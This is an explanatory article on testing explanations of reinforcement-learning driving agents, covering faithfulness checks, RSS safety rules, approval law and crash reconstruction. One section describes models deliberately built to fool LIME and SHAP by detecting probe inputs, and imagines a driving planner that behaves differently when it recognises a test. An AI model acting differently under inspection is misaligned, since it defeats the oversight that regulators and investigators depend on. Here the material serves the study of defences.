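These rates apply only to this collection, which Yu and colleagues chose to cover many kinds of scene. One person labelled most of it. Still, the text was least reliable in judging lanes and gaps, the judgements an explanation of the running example would need most.

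Among the 100 reliable texts, 26 didn't match the path. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 paths that matched their text. A mismatch was therefore a useful warning sign, although most mismatched paths were safe.

Detecting mismatches between the text and the path automatically is difficult because following a bend can look like a lane change if the software has only coordinates. Yu and colleagues had language models compare the two. Adding the path's position relative to the lanes raised the F1 scores of all four models they tried, from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82, but false alarms remained common.

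An engineer could split each sentence of a lane-changing agent's explanation into separate claims. "A faster car was 30 m behind" describes the road, and the engineer can check it against the input table and an independent sensor record. "I moved left" describes the manoeuvre, which the engineer can check against the recorded path. "To drive faster" is a claim about the cause, which no recording of the drive can confirm, so the engineer has to examine the reward breakdown or rerun the decision with the truck removed.

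These checks require the car to save the sentence together with the input table, the action scores and the versions of both models. The car should save the sentence when it makes the decision. If an investigator asks a language model for a reason weeks later, the model may give a different one, and by then it may also have information about the crash.

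## Testing whether an explanation is true and whether it helps

An explanation of a lane change implies predictions about what the agent would have done in slightly different traffic. An engineer who has the saved input table and the network can test these predictions, whichever method produced the explanation. Suppose the explanation of the invented lane change reads: "The agent moved left because the truck was slow. Traffic in the right lane made no difference." The engineer can test it in this order:

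| Step | Test in the running example | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Change the supposed cause | Set the truck's speed to 25 m/s and leave it 40 m ahead | The agent still moves left by the same margin |
| 2. Change something declared irrelevant | Add a car 60 m behind in the right lane | The margin between left and keep drops from 0.3 to zero |
| 3. Randomise the network's weights | Explain the scores of many random networks for the same table | The explanation still usually blames the truck's speed |
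| 4. Add noise, then retrain | Shift each distance by up to 0.5 m, then train five new agents | The main reason changes although the decision doesn't |
| 5. Compare methods | Explain the same margin with a different method | The other method gives the truck's speed no weight |
| 6. Choose the hard cases | Repeat the tests on lane changes and near misses | The explanation passes on an open road but fails with a faster car close behind |

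The engineer should write down the expected result before each test, including how far the margin may move before the explanation fails. Otherwise almost any result can seem to support the explanation. If an edit produces impossible traffic, the test is inconclusive.

### Changing causes and bystanders

An explanation that listed every number in the table as a cause would pass any test of those causes, so the engineer also has to test the numbers an explanation rules out. It helps to record the margin as well as the action. If speeding up the truck lowered the margin from 0.3 to 0.05, the agent would still move left, but the truck's speed clearly mattered.

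Researchers often measure performance instead. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they commonly remove the features that an explanation marks as critical and check whether the agent performs much worse, then remove the other features and expect little change. This test is too coarse for a single lane change, because wrongly keeping the lane in the running example lowers the expected reward by only 0.3, which could disappear in the average over a whole drive.

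Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, automatically test single claims with a system called FAX. A language model drafts an explanation and splits it into claims. To test each doubtful claim, FAX edits the agent's situation and runs the agent again, up to three times. It keeps claims that pass, removes or rewrites those that the agent's behaviour contradicts, and omits or hedges those with inconclusive results.

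The system was tested on agents in Crafter, an open-world game, which had learned from different rewards. One of them, for example, lost reward for attacking monsters. For each explanation, another language model wrote five predictions of what the agent would do after a particular edit, and the researchers ran the agent to see which came true. Faithfulness is the share that did. All scores run from 0 to 1 and are averages over 41 scenarios:

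| System | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard of explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Simple language-model baseline | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Language model that uses tools and reviews its own draft | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The language models made the explanations far more readable but no more faithful, and asking a model to review its own draft hardly helped. FAX did much better, but more than half of the predictions drawn from its explanations still failed. FAX also had an advantage because its own checks work the same way as the benchmark, by editing a situation and running the agent.

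Kim and colleagues also warn about benchmarks built on familiar tasks. If a model is usually right, an evaluator can predict its output by working out the right answer, without using the explanation. Similarly, anyone can predict that a car will brake at a red light. Test cases are most useful when the agent does something a sensible driver wouldn't, such as pulling out in front of a car that the simulator left out of its table.

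### Randomising the network's weights

An explanation of a trained network should depend on what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers. They replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the saliency maps each time. Maps from plain gradients changed, as did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Maps from Guided BackProp, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, stayed the same however many layers they randomised. So did maps from Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM and Guided BackProp.

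The unchanged maps looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects. An edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced similar pictures. In another test, the researchers trained networks to memorise shuffled image labels. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the network had learned nothing about what digits look like.

In traffic, distance could have the same effect as the outlines. A method that always gave the nearest vehicle the highest score would look sensible on any road, but it would give the same answer for a random network. The engineer needs to test many random networks on many decisions, because with only two vehicles a random network may well put the truck first by chance. A language model that receives only the traffic and the action fails the test immediately, since it has no information about the network's weights.

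Later work qualified the 2018 results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that those results depend on the task. Guided BackProp passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that don't modify the gradients, including a version of SHAP, do respond to randomised weights.

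Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, ran the test on deep Q-networks, the type of network in the running example. They compared five methods that hide or blur parts of the screen, using 1,000 states from each of four games. Most of the methods depended on the learned weights. The clearest exception was Noise Sensitivity, whose maps depended little on the output layer, where the network computes its action scores. The cause was its formula, which adds up the changes in all the scores:

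saliency = ½ · Σ [Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)]²

Here s′ is the state after blurring, and the sum runs over all actions a. If deleting the truck raised all five scores in the running example by 1.0, this formula would give the truck a saliency of 2.5, although the margin between left and keep would still be 0.3. When Huber and colleagues used only the chosen action's score, the maps depended much more on the learned weights. The margin is better still for a lane change, because an equal rise in both scores cancels out.

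### Noise and retraining

A small sensor error shouldn't change the main reason for a decision unless it changes the decision. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, compare the relative change in the explanation with the relative change in the input and take the worst case among nearby inputs:

instability = max ( ‖(e − e′)/e‖ / ‖(x − x′)/x‖ )

Here x is the input, e is its explanation, and the prime marks the noisy versions. If a 1% error in the truck's distance changed the truck's contribution from 1.05 to 0.84, a drop of 20%, the ratio would be 20. The formula needs adjusting for the table in the running example because many entries are zero, and it can't divide by zero. An engineer could instead divide each change by the usual range of that input.

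Stability isn't evidence that an explanation is true, since a method that always named the truck as the cause would get a perfect score of zero. Some explanations should also change abruptly. The agent moves left when the rear car is 27 m away but keeps its lane when the car is 26 m away, so the reasons for those two decisions should differ.

Retraining shows how widely an explanation applies. Separate training runs on the same data can produce different models, as Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) note in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Suppose a developer trains five agents with the same reward and different random seeds, and all five move left. If three respond to the truck's speed and two only to its distance, the explanation may be right about the agent in the car, but it would be wrong as a description of what agents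 learn from this reward and simulator. The developer would have to test it again after every software update.

### When methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods give conflicting results for the same prediction. In a separate online study, the researchers showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, the participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

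The interviewees rarely compared raw values, which mean different things in different methods. They looked at which inputs came out on top, in what order, and with which sign. The simplest of the paper's measures is the share of the top k inputs that two methods have in common:

feature agreement = (inputs in both top-k lists) / k

Suppose SHAP ranks the truck's speed, the truck's distance and the rear car's distance highest, while gradient saliency ranks the truck's distance, the rear car's distance and the ego vehicle's speed highest. The two methods share two of their top three inputs, so their agreement is 0.67. But gradient saliency's top three leaves out the truck's speed, which is the reason the explanation gives for the lane change.

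Benchmarks don't show which method to prefer in such cases. Xiong and colleagues compared seven methods on agents that play games from tables of numbers. On a pole-balancing task, their own method, TabularSHAP, ranked first when they replaced the most important inputs with zeros but sixth when they added noise to those inputs. In the Atari study by Huber and colleagues, the ranking depended on whether they masked the screen with black or with random noise. When they used noise and measured how much better the chosen action was than the others, randomly generated maps scored slightly better than all five methods in two of the four games.

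An engineer should first check that both methods explain the same margin against the same baseline. If they do and still disagree, the engineer can look for an edit for which they predict different results. Here, the engineer could raise the truck's speed without changing its position. The margin should fall if SHAP is right and stay about the same if gradient saliency is right.

Two explanation methods can agree and still be wrong, since methods that fill in missing inputs the same way can make the same mistake. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods agree more about them. That could spare users some confusion, but the agreement would no longer be independent evidence that an explanation is true.

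### Lane changes and near misses

Lane changes are rare, so a random sample of decisions would contain too few to test the explanations well. The engineer should instead collect lane changes, near misses such as moves that made another driver brake harder than 4 m/s², and decisions in which the agent almost changed lanes.

Explanations may be better or worse in near misses than on average. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains extra models alongside the agent to estimate what influences it. Their combined prediction matched the agent's action more than 90% of the time when the decision was most important. A driving agent's explanations could instead be worse in near misses if these were rare in its training. Near misses will also be rare in the test set. An explanation method that passes on 20 out of 20 could still have a true failure rate as high as 14%, at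 the 95% confidence level.

### Models built to deceive an explainer

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a developer can also deliberately build a model that makes these methods give misleading explanations. Both methods feed a model many altered copies of an input and fit a simple weighted sum to the results. The altered copies often look unlike real data, so a program can learn to recognise them. The deceptive model uses a biased rule for inputs that look real and a harmless rule for all others.

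The biased rules in the experiment used nothing but race or sex. The table shows how often the deception, using one harmless feature, removed the real reason from first place in the explanation:

| Data | LIME deceived | SHAP deceived | Real cases where the model built to fool SHAP kept the biased decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal reoffending | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Crime in communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
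| Credit applications | 91% | 85% | 80% |

Deceiving SHAP made the model depart from the biased rule in 9% to 25% of real cases, while the models built to deceive LIME always followed it in real cases.

These classifiers worked on personal and community records, but a driving planner could use the same trick. It could ignore the rear car in ordinary traffic and respond strongly to it whenever the input table looked artificial. Judging by the SHAP values, the planner would then appear to take the rear car into account. Slack and colleagues found that the deception failed when the program couldn't tell altered inputs from real ones, which is a strong reason to let the simulator rebuild the traffic after every edit. If the engineer moves the rear car to 15 m this way, the planner can't recognise the table as a test unless simulated numbers are noticeably cleaner than sensor readings. Researchers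 were still proposing defences in 2025, including *SHLIME*.

### Whether people do better with the explanation

A true explanation can still be useless to the person who receives it. Studies measure satisfaction (whether people like an explanation), trust (whether they are willing to rely on the car) and prediction (whether they can tell what the car will do next). For a safety driver, the outcome that matters is whether they stop dangerous lane changes in time and leave safe ones alone.

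Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ratings of satisfaction or confidence measure only opinions. In the COViz study, for example, participants tended to prefer the explanations that helped them least. Gyevnar and Towers recommend asking people to predict the agent's next action, identify its goal or find a change that would alter its decision, and timing their answers. They warn that the next action may be easy to guess. On a motorway, "keep the lane" is nearly always right, so a study of lane changes needs a balanced set of scenes.

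In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants predicted an agent's next action significantly more accurately after reading an explanation generated by the paper's own method than before. However, the agents weren't driving cars, and participants didn't have to act on their predictions within a time limit.

*What Did My Car Say?* (2024) tested wrong explanations on 232 people in a simulated driving study. Errors in the explanations made participants less comfortable, less satisfied and less willing to rely on the car instead of taking control. They also lowered confidence in the car's driving, although a wrong explanation isn't itself a driving error. Participants relied on the car more when the driving was difficult, which may be when they were least able to judge whether the car was right.

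Researchers often treat more trust as a success. *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019) varied the content of a car's spoken messages and assumed that trust should rise as drivers become more aware of the situation. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) measures trust separately from mental effort and the ability to find the cause of a failure, but it also predicts that explaining an agent's failures will make people trust the agent more. If an automated car has just pulled out 30 m ahead of a faster vehicle, a driver who understands the situation should probably trust the automated car less.

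Some evidence suggests that explanations can cause over-trust. Krishna and colleagues cite one study in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at detecting and correcting a model's mistakes, and another on whether misleading explanations can persuade experts to deploy a biased model. Neither study was about driving. A simulator study could test for over-trust directly by mixing safe and unsafe lane changes and giving drivers a true explanation, a reassuring false one or none. If drivers allow more unsafe lane changes after hearing "the lane is clear", the explanation has caused over-trust. If they also react late to true explanations, these are probably too demanding.

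An explanation helps engineers if they can use it to find a fault. Xiong and colleagues describe a computer-controlled fighter in an online game that repeated a basic attack when it should have followed with a special move. SHAP values for the missing move showed that the software had marked it as unavailable. The engineers traced this to a bug in the game's interface, which wrongly recorded that the fighter was off the ground. Once they fixed the bug, the fighter learned the right sequence. The repair is better evidence for the explanation than a fidelity score, although nobody measured how long the engineers would have taken to find the bug without the explanation.

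### What fits into a lane change

In the running example, the car behind would close the 30 m gap in six seconds. If the ego vehicle moves sideways at an average of 1 m/s, it takes four seconds to cover the 4 m into the next lane, and by then the gap has shrunk to 10 m.

Atakishiyev and colleagues say that a takeover, from the car's request to the driver's own manoeuvre, usually lasts a few seconds. They offer this as a general description rather than a measurement, and add that the timing varies with the situation. The systematic review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) separates takeover time from the time budget, which is how long the driver has, and from takeover performance, which is how well the driver copes. If the time budget is six seconds, a driver who needs three seconds to take over has three left to hear and understand an explanation, while a driver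 who needs five has only one.

The sentence "I moved left to drive faster than the truck, although a faster car was 30 m behind in that lane" has 20 words. At 150 words a minute, an ordinary speaking pace, it takes eight seconds to say. "Car behind on left" takes less than two. The time needed to compute an explanation rules out other uses:

| Explanation | Time needed | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
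| Fixed warning, such as "Car behind on left" | Under 2 s to say | Safety driver |
| Spoken sentence of 20 words | 8 s to say | Passenger, afterwards |
| Attribution scores | 0.003 to about 10 s to compute in one large game | Engineer |
| RACCER's counterfactual searches | 35 to 191 s to compute in the bike-sharing test | Engineer or investigator |
| Comparison with five retrained agents | About two hours at 25 minutes each | Engineer |

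Even a quick computation doesn't make attribution scores suitable for a driver, who would have to interpret numbers while watching the road.

A car could gain time by announcing the lane change three seconds before it starts to steer. The planner would then have to check the gap again before moving, because a car closing from behind at 5 m/s would be 15 m nearer. In the running example, the gap would shrink to 15 m, and the agent would no longer choose to move left.

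## Using explanations in safety cases, crash investigations and approval

An explanation that passes all of these tests is still only evidence about how one agent decides. A manufacturer that wants approval has to show that the whole vehicle is safe enough for public roads, and regulators increasingly expect it to do this in a safety case. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), defines a safety case as a structured argument, based on evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. For overtaking, part of one might look like this:

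| Claim | What an explanation can add | What the developer still needs |
|---|---|---|
| The planner takes cars behind into account | Removing the rear car raises the margin for moving left from 0.3 to 1.0 | The same check in many other situations |
| The tests cover the situations in which the agent's choice changes | The agent stays in lane once the rear gap shrinks to 26 m | Tests on both sides of that gap |
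| Investigators can reconstruct a lane change | Reruns show which inputs mattered | The saved inputs and the exact network |
| Fewer than one lane change in a million causes a crash | Nothing direct | Millions of lane changes |

Explanations probably help most in the second row. An engineer who knows that the choice flips at 26 m can test nine gaps from 20 to 60 m at six closing speeds from 0 to 15 m/s. These 54 tests would show whether the agent leaves more room for a car that is approaching faster. Without the explanation, the engineer might have tested only gaps of 10 m and 100 m and learned very little.

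Explanations can't support a claim that the crash rate is below a given limit. If a vehicle makes n lane changes without a crash, the true crash rate per lane change could be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million lane changes without a crash. Correct explanations of a thousand safe lane changes wouldn't reduce that number, because a crash may happen only in a combination of traffic that none of the thousand involved. Engineers can reduce the crash rate by using explanations to find and repair a fault, but the developer can't simply count the old planner's crash-free lane changes towards the repaired one.

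Safety standards were slow to cover learned planners. The review *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024) found that existing standards gave no specific guidance on designing AI-based functions and defined no acceptance criteria for them. The International Organization for Standardization was still developing a dedicated specification, ISO/PAS 8800, which it published in December 2024.

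### Blocking the lane change with a distance rule

Instead of explaining the agent, a developer can limit what it is able to do by adding a runtime safety rule. The best-known distance rule for this purpose comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed in 2017. It assumes a bad case. The car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind accelerates throughout its driver's reaction time and then brakes only moderately. The gap must be large enough to prevent a collision even then:

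d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the reaction time, and a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_min or harder, and the front car brakes no harder than b_max. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its stopping distance, and the last subtracts the front car's stopping distance. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

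After the invented lane change, the ego vehicle would be in front at 25 m/s, with the car in the left lane behind it at 30 m/s. Assuming the rear car has a reaction time of 1 s, accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the gap required by RSS is 30 + 1 + 128 − 39, or about 120 m. The actual gap is 30 m, so the lane change is not allowed. It also failed the MOBIL test with the original driver model, but that test is based on how hard the driver behind would normally brake, whereas the RSS gap allows for an emergency stop by the car in front.

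The parameters matter a great deal:

| Assumption | Cautious | Lenient | Almost instant reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | 1 s | 0.5 s | 0.125 s |
| Rear car's acceleration during it | 2 m/s² | 0 | 0 |
| Rear car's braking afterwards | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Front car's hardest braking | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Required gap | 120 m | 32 m | 27 m |
| Lane change with 30 m | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |

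With the cautious values, the car can record a complete reason for not changing lanes: "Left blocked: car behind at 30 m, 120 m required." Anyone who has the gap, the two speeds and the four parameters can check it with a calculator. Someone who thinks 120 m is excessive can say which parameter is wrong.

The rule that blocked the lane change doesn't explain why the agent chose to move left. The agent scored moving left at 8.4 and keeping its lane at 8.1, and the rule affected neither score. The car should record the agent's choice as well as the block, because an agent that often chooses blocked lane changes relies heavily on the rule, and a fault in the rule could let those lane changes through.

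If the lane change is blocked, the designers must also decide what the car should do instead. The same formula applies to the truck ahead, with the ego vehicle as the rear car. With the cautious values, the ego vehicle needs a gap of 92 m but has only 40 m. Keeping its lane at the same speed would also break the rule, so the designers need to make the car brake.

Cautious values would make lane changes rare in ordinary traffic as well. Even with both cars travelling at 30 m/s, the rule would require 103 m behind the ego vehicle, while cars following two seconds apart at that speed leave about 60 m between them. Developers will be tempted to choose less cautious values, and the table shows how easily that can turn a refusal into permission.

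The rule depends on correct input data. If a radar fault hides a car in the left lane, or the software omits the car from the data that both the agent and the rule receive, the rule allows the move because its data contain no car to check. A separate sensor for the rule would help with the radar fault, but an explanation of the agent would not.

### A highway agent with a safety rule

Yan and colleagues (2026) combined reinforcement learning with a different rule that, like RSS, tests whether a following car could stop in time if the car ahead braked as hard as possible. The software checks the gaps ahead and behind in the agent's own lane and in the neighbouring one, and allows a lane change only if both gaps in the neighbouring lane pass. The agent also earns its reward for speed only while the relevant gaps are safe, which encourages it to avoid unsafe positions before the rule intervenes.

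If the first network's choice fails the check, a second network trained without that action makes another choice, and a third can follow. The full system has up to 11 networks. In two-lane simulations, the share of drives without a collision was:

| Agent | Ordinary traffic | Traffic in which other cars may force their way in |
|---|---|---|
| Plain deep Q-network | 8.6% | 5.0% |
| Network that takes its highest-scoring action that passes the check | 100% | 38.0% |
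| Full system with up to 11 networks | 100% | 92.9% |

In the second row, a simple filter on the agent's scores prevented every collision in ordinary traffic, so the more elaborate design wasn't needed there and made a large difference only when other cars cut in. The plain network is a weak comparison, since it crashed in more than nine drives out of ten on two lanes but avoided collisions in 97.3% of drives in the paper's merging task.

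On a road with more lanes, the full system had no collisions in ordinary traffic but collided in 13.4% of drives when other cars might force their way in. The rule can stop the agent, but not other drivers, from creating a dangerous gap. When every gap fails the check, the paper's list of permitted actions still includes keeping the current speed, which may be a reasonable last resort but doesn't ensure the car is safe.

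These results are weak evidence about real motorways. The agent's top speed was 10 m/s (36 km/h), and the other cars started at 5 to 6 m/s. The multi-lane result comes from 1,000 drives of at most 40 seconds each, or less than 300 km in total at the average speed. Even with no collisions over that distance, the true collision rate could be as high as about one per 100 km, at the 95% confidence level.

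The paper also uses the same symbol for the human reaction time and the simulator's time step, which is 0.125 s. If both have that value, the rule assumes that drivers react far faster than people do. With this reaction time and the paper's maximum braking of 6 m/s² for both cars, the rule would allow the invented lane change (last column of the parameter table above). A developer who cites "no collisions with a safety rule" in a safety case should have to state the reaction time in the same sentence.

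Using 11 networks also makes the agent harder to explain. If the first network selected acceleration and the third selected the lane change, Shapley values for the first would explain an action the car never took. The log has to record which network made the final choice and which actions the rule had already rejected.

### What the law requires

Laws on automated vehicles mostly require evidence about behaviour. Where they require reasons, these are usually the manufacturer's reasons for thinking the vehicle is safe:

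| Law | Main evidence | Reasons required |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Tests in traffic scenarios and on roads, monitoring after sale | None from the planner for a single manoeuvre |
| UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Safety case, safety management system, monitoring in service | The manufacturer's argument that the vehicle is safe |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Safe and lawful driving, information for regulators and inspectors | None from the planner for a single manoeuvre |
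| EU AI Act | None directly for type-approved vehicles | Its transparency duties can reach vehicles only through vehicle law |

The newest rules are the UN's, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. A forum hosted by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each vehicle type before sale. The vehicles it covers include cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) describes the parallel Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which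 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

Regulation No. 185 had been adopted but was not yet in force in October 2026. According to a United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July, the regulation will apply from the date it specifies, except in countries that object or opt out. The underlying treaty gives countries six months to object. Guidance on how to structure the safety case is on the forum's agenda for November, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

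The UN rules rely more on the safety case and on monitoring vehicles in service than on tests with a fixed pass mark, according to the forum's March session report on GlobalAutoRegs. Siddartha Khastgir, quoted in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), calls the rules technology-neutral. A neural network and a set of handwritten rules therefore face the same requirements. A manufacturer may include attributions or counterfactuals as evidence in its safety case, but it could also rely on tests and a runtime safety rule alone.

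The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, since 2022. In the introduction to the regulation, the European Commission states that the assessment relies heavily on traffic scenarios. *A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) analyses how the regulation deals with systems that nobody can fully inspect. The regulation limits where and when the vehicle may drive itself, requires tests of the whole system's behaviour instead of the mechanisms of its components, and requires testing to continue on the road after approval. In the running example, an approval authority could therefore test whether the car pulls out 30 m ahead of a faster one without asking for the score of 8.4.

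The EU's small-series scheme also limits manufacturers to registering 1,500 vehicles of a type per year, according to the recitals reproduced by Europalov. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026, and Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that this lifted the limit for automated valet parking. The change does not apply to driverless cars that overtake on motorways.

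In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles under which authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard covers how the car drives, so a company doesn't have to show that the planner reasons like a careful driver. The Act also provides for inspectors who can investigate incidents and obtain information from the companies responsible. Computer Weekly's *Ignite, OST drive to solve autonomous vehicle challenges with AI* reports that UK authorities are opening applications to run automated taxis, buses and private-hire cars.

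The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have automatic logging and enough transparency for users to interpret their output. These requirements don't apply directly to vehicles covered by EU type approval, but the Commission has to take them into account when it writes future vehicle rules. Researchers at the University of York find that rules on explaining automated decisions, such as the "right to explanation" in EU data protection law, are too general to specify what an autonomous vehicle must explain, or to whom.

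### What the car has to record

EU law has required event data recorders for automated vehicles since the General Safety Regulation of 2019. The UN's draft regulation of January 2026 also included a data recorder for automated driving and a duty to report certain occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

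An earlier UN regulation, No. 157 on automated lane keeping, shows what such a recorder typically stores. The recorder saves a time-stamped entry when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over or starts an emergency manoeuvre. From these entries an investigator can tell whether the system or the driver was in control, which is often the first thing a court needs to know. The entries don't include the positions and speeds that the planner received or the scores it computed, so a car could comply with this kind of recording duty even if nobody could rerun its decision to move left.

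### Reconstructing a fatal crash

In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The University of York uses this crash to argue that explanations listing the road users a car observed and the road rules it acted on can serve as evidence of the causes. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which published its report in 2019, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's logs:

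| Time before impact | What the software recorded |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | First detection, classified as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | Classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 s | Classified as a bicycle |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle in the car's path, but a built-in delay holds back the response for one second |
| 0.2 s | Alarm sounds and the car begins to slow |

The car hit her at about 63 km/h. The logs showed that the software had detected her more than five seconds earlier, so the sensors hadn't missed her. But investigators couldn't tell from the logs alone why the software responded so late. They also needed to know how the developers had designed it. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it repeatedly failed to predict that she would walk in front of the car. The design also made no allowance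 for pedestrians who cross away from a marked crossing.

The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the Uber crash. Video from inside the car showed that she had been looking at her phone. The NTSB also blamed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor supervision of its drivers. Even a perfect explanation of the planner would not have revealed these failures.

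Uber's software computed labels and predicted paths that a person could read, which makes the crash a useful comparison even though it involved no lane change and, as far as the investigation showed, no policy trained by reinforcement learning. The network in the running example has no such readable steps, so investigators would have to rerun it with changed inputs after a crash.

*Why do self-driving cars crash?*, an article in *The Brighter Side of News*, describes work at King's College London on "actual causality", which means working backwards from a failure to find the earlier events that produced it. The researchers contrast this with failure statistics, which estimate how likely another crash is but can't explain a particular one. The number of possible causes grows quickly, because something the car detected long before the crash may have started the sequence. The team reports that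 its algorithm finds an explanation with orders of magnitude less computation than a baseline method.

Suppose the car behind had disappeared from the agent's input for two seconds before a crash. An investigator could restore the missing data, rerun the decision and find that the agent stayed in its lane. The missing data would then be a cause of the lane change. But the driver behind may also have braked late, and a rerun with earlier braking might avoid the crash too. Reruns can identify both causes, but a court still has to decide who was responsible for each.

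### Is tested behaviour enough?

The case for relying on tests is that they directly measure how the car drives, which is what can harm people. Mint's *It's pointless asking AI to 'explain' itself*, an opinion column about AI in general, argues that governments should track and test outcomes instead of demanding explanations. The evidence on explanation methods partly supports this argument, since different methods often disagree and a fluent explanation can be false. An authority would be making a serious mistake if it approved a planner because its explanations sounded sensible.

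However, tests can cover only the situations that someone thought to include, and Eriksson's analysis is a strong criticism of relying on them. Eriksson concludes that European approval never resolves the uncertainties about these vehicles, and that regulators instead keep adjusting both the rules and the technology after the vehicles are on the road, making the public subjects in an experiment. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, takes a milder view of the UN rules, calling them the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

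Eriksson's criticism doesn't by itself show that explanations would solve the problem. An explanation of the invented lane change also doesn't cover untested traffic conditions. It can help testers choose what to test next, which improves testing but doesn't replace it.

The argument for inspectable reasons is stronger after a crash. An injured driver needs to know why this crash happened and whether someone could have prevented it, rather than how often the car crashes. If nobody can trace the lane change to a missing input, a badly designed reward or a poorly chosen threshold, it is hard to hold anyone accountable for the fault. *Explanations for Lawyers* therefore aims to identify which explanations lawyers need in litigation over autonomous systems. Some legal scholars go further and want EU law to require manufacturers to design explainable vehicles, arguing that explanations affect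 how courts allocate risk and responsibility.

A manufacturer could easily meet a general duty to explain by attaching a language model that produces a reassuring sentence for every manoeuvre, without leaving anyone better informed. Checking the drive against traffic rules is more reliable. Computer Weekly's article describes a product from Ignite by Forvia Hella and Oxford Semantic Technologies that translates traffic laws into rules a computer can apply and records whether the car complied. If a neural network chose a lane change, this record could show that the change was lawful but not why the network chose it. Oxford Semantic Technologies' chief executive says that the product lets people "see exactly why a vehicle acts in a certain way", which would be true if the car had used the rules to make the decision.

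A more useful duty would require manufacturers to save what the planner received and computed, keep the exact version of the software, and let an independent investigator rerun the decision with changes. The investigator could then test the manufacturer's explanation rather than trust it. For the agent in the running example, the 25 inputs and five scores, saved once a second at four bytes each, would take up less than half a megabyte an hour. A planner that works directly from camera images would need far more storage, so its manufacturer might reasonably keep only data from the seconds around lane changes, hard braking and interventions by the safety rule.
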